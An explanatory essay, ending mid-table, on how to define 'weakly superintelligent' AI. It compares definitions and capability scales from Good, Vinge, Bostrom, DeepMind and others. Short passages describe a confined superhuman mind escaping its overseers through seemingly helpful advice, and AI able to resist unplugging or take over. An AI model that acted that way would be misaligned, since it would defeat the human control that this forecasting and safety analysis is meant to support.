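# Defining "Weakly Superintelligent": Superhuman in Some Domains Without Recursive Self-Improvement

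## What the phrase means and where its parts come from

"Weakly superintelligent" is a proposed name for an AI system that outperforms the best humans at some kinds of intellectual work, at a time when AI progress is not yet self-propelling. The phrase has no settled definition or canonical source. Writers have used similar phrases ("weak superhumanity", "weak superintelligence") since the 1990s, mostly to mean something else. The definition examined here is therefore a stipulation, and it should be judged by how useful it is to people who forecast AI.

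A system might prove theorems no human could prove, yet wrongly answer a user who asks whether someone who moved house last month can still register to vote, an error any election clerk would correct in seconds. Calling this system superintelligent requires explaining the error, while withholding the term means finding another word for a machine that outperforms every mathematician. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cautions against a quick verdict either way, because errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and excellence at one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability beyond it.

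One existing label for such a system is "savant". Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applies it to any computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. The label fits the theorem prover reasonably well. It also fits a pocket calculator, which Sotos gives as an example. Because calculators have long existed, the label is of little help to a forecaster who wants to know how close the world is to some drastic change.

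### The basic terms

A domain is a class of problems on which performance can be compared, such as chess, protein structure prediction or mathematical proof. A system is superhuman in a domain if it outperforms the best humans in it. This claim is incomplete unless it specifies which humans, what tools they can use and how much time they have. A machine that beats unaided experts may still lose to experts with software. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

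Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, but usage varies. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes partial AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, from full AGI, which handles roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own at or beyond that level. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects AGI as a milestone, arguing that AI systems do not gain all these abilities at the same time. For example, AI models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". This unevenness is called a jagged profile, and the theorem prover also has it.

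Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI speeds up the next improvement. It need not involve a program rewriting its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the process can involve a whole research operation of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of the work is not enough to show that gains are building on each other in this way.

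Not every such process keeps accelerating. Suppose that each redesign of a system improves it by the same proportion, that the first takes twelve months, and that neither the human staff nor the hardware grows. If each redesign takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3 months and so on), the total never exceeds 24 months, however many redesigns there are. If each takes twelve months, the pace holds steady. If each takes 50% longer than the one before (12, 18, 27 months), AI is still helping to improve AI, but progress slows because the problems get harder faster than the help grows. Only the halving schedule is a self-sustaining loop, in which progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips. In reality, the halving would have to stop at some point because experiments and computation take time, but the system could improve a great deal before then.

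A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. Takeoff is the passage from one stated level to a much higher one, and its speed depends on which two levels the forecaster picks. *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (not the later book of the same title), treats timelines and takeoff separately, though it uses neither term. Bostrom wrote that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away, or many decades, or centuries. He thought the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker, and in one scenario would take weeks or hours. A person can therefore hold a long timeline and expect a fast takeoff, or the reverse.

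### Good's inference and Bostrom's definition

Most later definitions descend from the one the statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would, he argued, be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

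Good's definition concerns only ability. Self-improvement follows from the word "all", because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines. The argument needs only that last ability, so it would not apply to a machine that surpassed everyone at everything except machine design. It therefore makes sense to speak of great ability without self-improvement. This separation looks more secure for chess than for mathematics or programming, because those two are close to AI research.

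Good's premises also don't justify the word "unquestionably." They imply that a machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon, so the lengthening schedule above is consistent with everything he assumed. Vinge thought a runaway likely, but he also described how it might not happen. In that scenario, hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the complex design work that sustains it, leaving some very powerful machines and no way to improve them further.

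Bostrom's definition, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is now the usual reference point. Under it, an intellect is a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, *AI as IA*, 2025). "Virtually all" is a little looser than Good's "all", so a system could fall short in a few domains and still qualify. Bostrom left open how anyone might build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious.

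This definition does not include self-improvement, which Bostrom elsewhere treats as one route to superintelligence among several. The 2009 essay describes a "seed AI", an easily modified system that makes a smarter version of itself, which then makes a still smarter one, with each cycle faster than the last. But the essay also says the transition to superintelligence might be gradual and spread over many systems, so Bostrom's account allows for superintelligence without an intelligence explosion. "Weakly superintelligent", as used here, requires superhuman ability in only some domains rather than virtually all. It also goes further than Bostrom by excluding a self-sustaining loop of improvement by definition, whereas Good expected an explosion to result.

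Erler and Müller report that Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in one area and are useless outside it. The examples they give are Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. The theorem prover's limits are harder for a user to see, because it attempts a question about voter registration and gets it wrong, whereas Deep Blue could not attempt one at all. Erler and Müller also wonder whether narrow superintelligences could coexist stably for any length of time, since some people might expect AGI, and then perhaps an intelligence explosion, to follow soon after. If that expectation is right, "weakly superintelligent" describes a short phase, though it may be the phase a forecaster most needs to recognise.

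### The older meaning of "weak"

The phrase can be confused with an earlier use of "weak" that has nothing to do with the number of domains. That use comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, in an argument about confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could hold superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to free them.

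Vinge called this "fast thinking" form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity", and thought that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. (If it ran a million times faster than the people outside, three of their weeks would be more than 57,000 years for it.) "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be, but offered the analogy of a dog's mind run at enormous speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

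Bostrom applied the contrast to the word "superintelligence". In *FAQ*, a message to an online discussion list, Bostrom (1998) described weak superintelligence as a human-like brain running at an accelerated clock speed, perhaps after being uploaded to a computer. Strong superintelligence would be better in quality as well as faster. A revised version, Bostrom (2003), adds a reason to doubt that the line is sharp. A human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle work out anything that a computer can compute. The difference in kind might then be only a difference in time and memory, but the calculation could take longer than any human lifetime, so the dog analogy still holds in practice.

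The superintelligence entry on LessWrong, a community site for discussing reasoning and AI, instead separates "weak" from "strong" by where the intelligence comes from. "Weak" superintelligence develops from humans, through brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering or cognitive drugs, while "strong" superintelligence does not share the architecture of the human brain. The AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* entry, which has the same text, was last updated in December 2024, so this usage is not just historical. The three senses differ even on ordinary cases.

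| Case | Speed sense (Vinge, Bostrom) | Origin sense (LessWrong) | Sense examined here |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uploaded human mind running a thousand times faster | Weak | Weak | Weak only if no self-sustaining loop is under way |
| An AI on a new architecture, human in quality, running a thousand times faster | Weak | Strong | Weak only if no self-sustaining loop is under way |
| A person whose altered brain is faster and also better in kind | Strong | Weak | Outside the definition, which concerns AI systems |
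| The theorem prover that fails on voting rules | Neither | Neither | Weak, if no self-sustaining loop is under way |

The speed sense is the more confusing one because it is nearly the opposite of the new sense. Vinge's weakly superhuman mind can do everything a person can do, including AI research, a million times faster, so few systems would be better placed to start a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement. A reader who knows the 1993 essay could take "weakly superintelligent" to mean an entity that is about to transform the world, when the speaker means one that has not begun to do so.

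Bostrom's 2014 book replaced the pair with three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that each form suits different tasks, with the collective form doing best on work that splits into parallel parts, but that each could eventually produce the others. The three forms describe how a mind might be better than ours, but they do not help with a mind that is better in some domains and worse in others.

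### The working sense and the choices it leaves open

In the working sense, a system is weakly superintelligent when it is superhuman in some domains and there is no self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI. Superhuman performance is a testable property of the system, while the absence of a loop is a fact about the research going on around it. A theorem prover could therefore lose the label without any change in its abilities if a laboratory elsewhere started such a loop.

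Any definition of this kind must specify how far above humans the system has to be. Narrowly beating the best specialist is a much weaker requirement than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", and some writers already use "weakly superhuman" for that slim margin. Which humans the system is compared with matters as much as the margin. *Keep the Future Human* reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise, and a theorem prover that beats every individual mathematician might still lose to the whole profession working together for a year.

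A definition of "weakly superintelligent" also has to specify how many domains a system must be superhuman in. If one is enough, a pocket calculator qualifies. If the system must be superhuman in virtually all domains, the phrase is no longer distinct from Bostrom's "superintelligence". Sotos illustrates the two ends with a hypothetical chart of twenty domains, on which a savant exceeds humans in two and a superintelligence in seventeen. The systems that puzzle forecasters fall somewhere between. Their position depends partly on how domains are counted, since one person might treat mathematics as a single domain while another counts algebra, geometry, number theory and a dozen more separately.

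The remaining choice is what counts as no self-improvement. On the strictest reading, an AI is disqualified if it makes even one useful contribution to the design of its successor. A much looser reading excludes only what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. The working sense depends on what makes progress speed up, not on who does the work. It therefore allows for a laboratory where AI writes most of the code, which the strictest reading would exclude, as long as progress still speeds up only when the laboratory hires more people or buys more chips.

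## The case for reserving "superintelligence" for nearly all domains

Many people would object to the term "weakly superintelligent" regardless of self-improvement, because they think a system that excels at only some kinds of work is not even weakly superintelligent. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture on the dangers of AI, explained that a definition like Bostrom's needs "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. If a few domains were enough, existing computers would already count as superintelligent, and there would be no arrival date to forecast.

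Bostrom also gave a reason based on consequences. In a passage from his 2014 book that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, he expected software to keep overtaking people at specific tasks, but he thought some profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". Suppose that developing a drug takes ten steps of a year each. If machines do nine of the steps instantly, the total falls from ten years to one, but the remaining step still depends on people, who can refuse to do it. A machine that also does that step instantly removes both the delay and people's ability to stop the process. On this view, the last few domains matter more than all the earlier ones, so "superintelligence" should refer only to machines that surpass people in those domains too.

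Breadth also matters in a conflict between a person and an AI system. Someone losing to Deep Blue can switch to a different contest or unplug the machine, because Deep Blue has no abilities outside chess. Neither option would help much against a system that is better than people at virtually everything, including anticipating attempts to unplug it.

Even within a single domain, "superintelligence" can overstate a system's ability. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, misjudges. White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and a person can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until enough moves have been played for its search to reach the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. A program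 can therefore be superhuman at chess, in the sense that it beats people, and still judge some positions worse than they do. This is a reason not to apply the word one domain at a time. But a system that beat everyone at nearly everything could still have similar blind spots, so a definition that reserves the word for nearly all domains would have to allow for them.

### How high DeepMind sets the bar

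*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, adopts a demanding version of the strict definition. It uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial general superintelligence) for a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. It explicitly excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

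The definition also requires an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, roughly the effort of a whole research field or a large corporation. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of skilled work. The ASI would have to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

The imagined experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Some cut-off is needed because otherwise people could match any machine by building an ASI and giving it the problem. A fixed date keeps the standard constant, but the standard gradually becomes outdated, since a system could beat the experts of 2010 and still lose to a research field equipped with the AI of 2026.

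Genewein and colleagues considered an even stricter test, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would pass if adding a large group of humans to it made virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this test partly because people with AI tools might keep contributing far into the superintelligent range, which could make the bar much higher. They also thought the name would mislead, because even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to put the system to work on things that humans find worthwhile.

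The Legg-Hutter score is the formal measure behind these informal definitions. It is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and Genewein and colleagues don't use it literally. They use it to justify treating intelligence as a continuum with ASI well above AGI, which removes the need to fix the exact point where AGI becomes ASI.

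An average score is a poor measure of breadth. Suppose human experts score 50 in each of ten equally weighted domains. A system that scores 60 in every domain averages 60, and so does one that scores 100 in six domains and zero in the other four. Only the first is superhuman in every domain, and the second looks much more like the AI that people have built. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may have jagged profiles, and their requirement of "virtually all" domains would exclude the second system whatever its average.

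That requirement still depends on somebody's list of domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that any way of sorting and weighting all possible goals and environments to produce a single scale or a definite threshold is arbitrary. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to date when a system became superintelligent. It matters less for the most capable systems, because a system that beat large groups of experts on any reasonable list would count as superintelligent however the domains were weighted. It matters most for systems in the middle of the range, which can qualify under one reasonable list and fail under another.

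In the DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues remark that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but never above it, would "arguably" also be a form of superintelligence. This makes sense because no human is an expert in everything, and a machine as good as specialists in law, surgery and metallurgy would have a range nobody has ever had. They place such a system between AGI and ASI but don't name it, since they don't need a name for the questions they address. A forecaster who expects such a system long before an ASI probably does need a name for it.

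### Savants, and how much of the danger they carry

If AlphaFold isn't called a "superintelligence", it needs another name, such as "savant". Sotos prefers "savant" to the alternative of calling such systems "narrow superintelligence" and Bostrom's kind "general superintelligence". He rejected that alternative because it is wordier and because it "corrupts" the definition that Good and Bostrom had given. The wordiness is a minor fault, and Erler and Müller report that Bostrom himself allowed for domain-specific superintelligences, which weakens the charge of corruption.

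"Savant" also suggests someone helpless outside one speciality. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the word in this way for AI that is superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere. She groups savants and superintelligences together as "hyperintelligent" AI. Her description of savants fits AlphaFold, but it is a worse fit for a system that is superhuman at mathematics and programming and roughly as good as an ordinary office worker at most other things.

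Sotos keeps the strict meaning of "superintelligence" but denies that superintelligence in this sense is the urgent danger. He argues that an intelligence can do harm only through the things it is connected to, such as weapons, laboratories or communications, and that a malicious person with the right savant software can use many of the same things. Because a superintelligence would by definition have to excel at biotechnology, Sotos expects software with that skill to exist before any superintelligence does. People could then use that software to design a plague.

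He backs this with a calculation. Let N be the number of independent actors who are able to end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The median time that civilisation survives is then

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same annual chance shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

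These small numbers come from the assumption that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a far more dangerous machine, with a 5% chance each year of ending civilisation, and calculates that it is equivalent to about 50,000 extra biologists. Adding that machine to the world of 3,000 biologists cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Sotos answers that 50,000 people with the power to end civilisation are both nearer and more probable than software that wants to kill everyone. That may be right, but it is a prediction about the spread of biotechnology, which the formula can't settle. The argument does show that a large part of the danger may come from narrow systems in human hands, and that a forecaster who watches only for superintelligence in the strict sense could miss it.

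### When people use the plain word anyway

Defenders of the strict definition can't make others follow it, whatever its merits. People mostly want to talk about the AI they have, which is somewhat general and in some respects better than any human, and "superintelligence" is a short, impressive word for it. Some people who fear an AI takeover would therefore give up that word and use a separate term for what they fear. One candidate is "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could match it only by changing themselves drastically. The term is deliberately clumsy so that few people will use it in casual conversation or advertising, which gives its meaning a better chance of lasting.

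Bostrom's own book set a precedent by using "strong superintelligence", rather than the plain word, for an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. But "strong" already had a different meaning in the field by then, which shows that a special name can be misunderstood as easily as a plain one.

The broadest use of the word so far is official. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the reasoning that today's frontier systems do far more than imitate or automate separate pieces of human intelligence. But the order gives the new term the definition that federal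 law already gives AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it includes spam filters and programs that recommend films.

The executive order leaves the wording of existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged for now, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which could be narrower.

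The order falls short of proving that the strict meaning is lost, because the change came from a president and not from ordinary speakers drifting toward a looser use. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's explanation that the aim was to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on it. Compliance has also been patchy. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and "AI" in the names of half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to the "high bar" of superintelligence, which is roughly the strict meaning.

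The word now has at least two public meanings, so a writer can't assume that readers have the strict one in mind. "Weakly superintelligent" has the same problem. An official who has learned that "Super Intelligence" means AI might think a weakly superintelligent system is a feeble AI system.

### Defining the danger by power or by impact

If the feared thing does get its own name, it becomes important to separate an AI that nobody could restrain from one that people can still restrain but that could build the unrestrainable kind, because the two call for different precautions. The only real precaution against the first kind is not to build it, since oversight comes too late once an AI is beyond restraint. With the second kind, people can still ration its computing power, inspect its research and guard against theft of the hardware it would need to build a successor. It might produce that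 successor within months or a few years if given a large data centre, but might never manage it with very few chips. A weakly superintelligent system could be of this second kind, since the working sense requires only that no self-sustaining loop is under way, and the system might still be able to start one.

"Overwhelming" is a flawed label for a level of intelligence because whether an AI can overwhelm a society also depends on that society's defenses. The same AI might defeat a society with careless computer security and fail against one that had prepared for it. "Takeover-capable AI" describes the danger more directly. It also doesn't imply that an AI would need a different class of intelligence to take over, since people have seized countries without being much cleverer than those they then ruled.

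Those who like "overwhelming" can answer that this dependence is useful because it draws attention to two ways of staying safe, not building AI that powerful and making civilisation harder to overwhelm. That is sound advice, but the dependence makes the term harder to use for forecasting. A laboratory can test whether a model proves theorems better than mathematicians do. To judge whether the model could take over, someone would also have to assess power grids, police forces and every other AI in operation, and the answer could change overnight even if the model stayed the same.

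The number of AIs also matters. A million copies of a moderately superhuman system might be easy to contain individually but overwhelming if they coordinate. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so under their definition the collective could qualify even if no single copy does.

Another approach is to classify AI by its effects instead of its intelligence. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to change society radically, by whatever route. Applying the term does not require counting domains or comparing a machine with human experts. It could apply to a savant that enough people used, but not to an ASI that was never switched on.

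The DeepMind report gives a reason to take the first of those possibilities seriously. Suppose the computing cost of a given AI workload falls by three quarters each year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative estimate. A task that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. Almost anyone could afford work that only the richest companies can afford now, even if the best models never improved. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization" and expect it to affect jobs, education and politics. They warn that costs could fall more slowly if the useful models keep growing. Still, the scenario shows how AI could transform a society without anything close to an ASI.

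The drawback of defining AI by its impact is that the impact comes late and has many causes. Two forecasters who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about whether it will be transformative, because one expects companies to adopt it quickly and the other expects regulators to step in. The strict definition of superintelligence at least concerns capabilities, which people could in principle measure before releasing the system.

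### What the strict use gains and what it leaves unnamed

The benefit of the strict definition is clearest in law. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, Giella reports. Such a ban would affect no existing system under DeepMind's definition. It would outlaw AlphaFold if superhuman performance in one domain were enough, and spam filters under the executive order's definition. Only the strict meaning lets people debate the proposal as a warning about future machines, which is evidently how it is meant. It also lets readers compare forecasts from 2014 and 2026 knowing that both are about the same kind of event.

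A drawback of reserving "superintelligence" for nearly all domains is that it leaves current AI systems without a name. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, let alone ASI. They list recent AI achievements that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system, with draft fixes. Calling the systems that did these things "not superintelligent" is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish them from much simpler software such as a spam filter.

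| System | Sotos | Genewein and colleagues | The White House | Working sense, with no self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter no better than a careful person | No name | Neither AGI nor ASI | Super Intelligence | Not superintelligent |
| AlphaFold | Savant | Neither AGI nor ASI | Super Intelligence | Weak, if one domain is enough |
| The theorem prover that fails on voting rules | Savant, if it excels in only a few domains | Not ASI; AGI if it matches the median person at most tasks | Super Intelligence | Weak |
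| An expert at nearly everything that never beats the best humans | No name | Between AGI and ASI | Super Intelligence | Not superintelligent |
| A system that beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts at nearly everything | Superintelligence | ASI | Super Intelligence | Full superintelligence |

There is a strong case for reserving the noun "superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman in nearly all domains, because people who hear of "a superintelligence" will reasonably expect it to be formidable at any task. The adjective is more flexible because a speaker can attach a domain to it. Calling AlphaFold "superintelligent at protein structure prediction" makes a limited, checkable claim and does not imply that AlphaFold is a superintelligence. "Weakly superintelligent" is also defensible if the speaker names the domains.

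The fourth row of the table describes a machine with expert ability in every field and superhuman ability in none. It fails the working definition, and naming the domains would not change that, although it could probably replace far more human workers than the theorem prover could. The strict use of "superintelligence" therefore leaves two quite different kinds of system without a name, and "weakly superintelligent" names only the kind that is superhuman in only some domains.

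## Grading superintelligence by margin and by number of domains

If superintelligence comes in degrees, a system that surpasses people in only some domains can have a measurable degree of it. That degree depends on the system's margin, which is how far it outperforms people within a domain, and its breadth, which is the number of domains in which it does so. A chess program has a large margin and almost no breadth, while a machine that is expert at nearly everything but never beats the best humans has great breadth and no margin. Most proposed scales define one of these quantities carefully and the other loosely.

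### Margin within one domain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry last updated in 2016, grades a machine's performance inside a single domain on five levels:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: beats every human most of the time, and beats most humans every time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than every human by a significant margin.
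- Optimal: nothing could do better.

"Weakly" here describes how far a system outperforms humans at one kind of task. A chess program that beats the world champion in seven games out of ten, and never loses to a club player, is weakly superhuman at chess, whatever else it can do. The working sense instead limits the number of domains in which a system is superhuman, so a weakly superintelligent system might be strongly superhuman in its best domains. Someone who confuses the two senses would expect only a small lead from a system that can prove theorems far beyond any mathematician.

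Yudkowsky's own definition of superintelligence is demanding in both margin and number of domains. It requires a system to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. He includes "optimal" because people can already perform perfectly in some domains. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, and even a superintelligence could only draw against a perfect player. Any count of superhuman domains needs a similar allowance, because otherwise no machine could qualify in every domain.

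The scale has no level for a system that beats nearly everyone in a field but regularly loses to its best specialists. It also gives no figure for a "significant" margin, so two people could watch the same chess match and disagree about whether the winner was weakly or strongly superhuman.

### Breadth, from two columns to five levels

The best-known scheme that grades both margin and number of domains is Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) reproduces it as a grid. The rows compare a system's performance with that of skilled adults. The columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The examples in the grid show where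 systems stood in 2024.

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Human workers hired through a website |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
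| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, none yet |

No human can match a pocket calculator at arithmetic, and the grid keeps calculators out of the superhuman row only by classing them as something other than AI. A system that is superhuman at proof, programming and protein structure but ordinary at most other things is harder to place. It is too broad for "Superhuman Narrow AI" and too narrow for "artificial superintelligence", and the grid has no cell in between. One workaround is to enter the system twice, as the grid already does for language models, which it lists as competent at short essays and simple coding and as emerging overall. A double entry is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the system is superhuman in two domains or forty.

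Zhang and colleagues insert a "Broad" column between the other two for what they call specialized generalists. Such a system surpasses 90% of human experts in at least one domain and does at least as well as an unskilled person at nearly everything else. It advances in stages as its expertise spreads from one domain to about 20% of everyday tasks, and then to about 90%. The 20% figure comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effects. Zhang and colleagues infer that a fifth of all skills would be enough for nearly 80% of typical situations, but they don't test this. Their column roughly matches the spread of abilities in a weakly superintelligent system, but its margin is too low, because one expert in ten could still do as well as a system at the 90th percentile.

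Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and define five levels of it above zero. A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of similar tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers several domains that require different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. They place AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

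G.3 fills the gap in the grid. But the definitions use phrases such as "operate successfully", which don't specify a margin. ChatGPT-3.5 reached G.3 without coming close to the best humans in most of what it did. Breadth is therefore meaningful only relative to a standard of performance. One system could be G.4 by the standard of an ordinary office worker, G.3 by the standard of a good specialist and G.1 by the standard of the best human alive. A grade such as "G.3 at strongly superhuman" combines a level from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with one from Yudkowsky, and is more informative than either alone.

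### A formula for coverage

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, replaces levels of breadth with a fraction. The tester sorts tasks into families, which correspond to domains, and gives the same tasks to the AI and to groups of human experts. For each family, the tester then calculates a standardized margin:

standardized margin = (AI's average score − experts' average score) ÷ standard error

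The standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Coverage is the share of families in which the standardized margin reaches a threshold. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2. A system that reaches the threshold in 12 of 20 families has a coverage of 0.6.

Unlike a two-column grid, a fraction can describe any position between narrow and general. The problem is that the standardized margin depends on the number of tasks as well as the size of the AI's lead. Suppose an AI leads the experts by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 20 ÷ √400, or 1 point, so the standardized margin is 2 and the AI passes. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 2 points, so the standardized margin is 1 and the AI fails with the same lead.

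| Tasks in the family | Standard error (points) | Smallest lead that passes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 25 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The formula therefore measures how confident a tester can be that the AI is ahead at all, not how far ahead it is. A company could get its model counted as superhuman by writing a longer test, since even a lead too small for any customer to notice would pass if the test were long enough.

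A system can also reach the threshold by luck. If it is exactly as good as the experts in all 20 families, it has about a 2.3% chance of passing in each family through random variation, and about a 37% chance of passing in at least one. This matters little if the label requires near-total coverage, as Chojecki's top level does, but it matters a lot if one superhuman domain is enough to make a system weakly superintelligent.

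A better rule would set a minimum lead and require the AI to exceed it by two standard errors. If the minimum is 10 points, the AI needs a lead of 18 points on a test with 25 tasks and 12 points on one with 400. As the test gets longer, the required lead falls towards 10 points rather than zero.

Chojecki's top level, which he equates with superintelligence, requires much more than coverage. For instance, self-improvement must be steady or accelerating in at least 80% of families, so a system that beat the experts at everything could still miss the level because its self-improvement had slowed. The coverage fraction has no such condition, so a definition of "weakly superintelligent" can use it alone to keep ability separate from self-improvement.

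### One invented profile on every scale

To compare the scales on a single case, the table gives invented scores out of 100 for one AI system and four human benchmarks in ten domains. The software in the last two columns is whatever specialists ordinarily use, excluding the AI under test.

| Domain | AI | Typical practitioner | Best individual, unaided | Best individual with software | Team with software |
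|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 92 | 40 | 70 | 75 | 88 |
| Programming | 88 | 45 | 72 | 78 | 90 |
| Protein structure | 90 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Chess | 99 | 50 | 80 | 99 | 99 |
| Translation | 84 | 60 | 82 | 86 | 92 |
| Medical diagnosis | 83 | 60 | 80 | 85 | 91 |
| Contract drafting | 70 | 60 | 85 | 88 | 93 |
| Teaching | 62 | 60 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Running a business | 35 | 55 | 85 | 87 | 92 |
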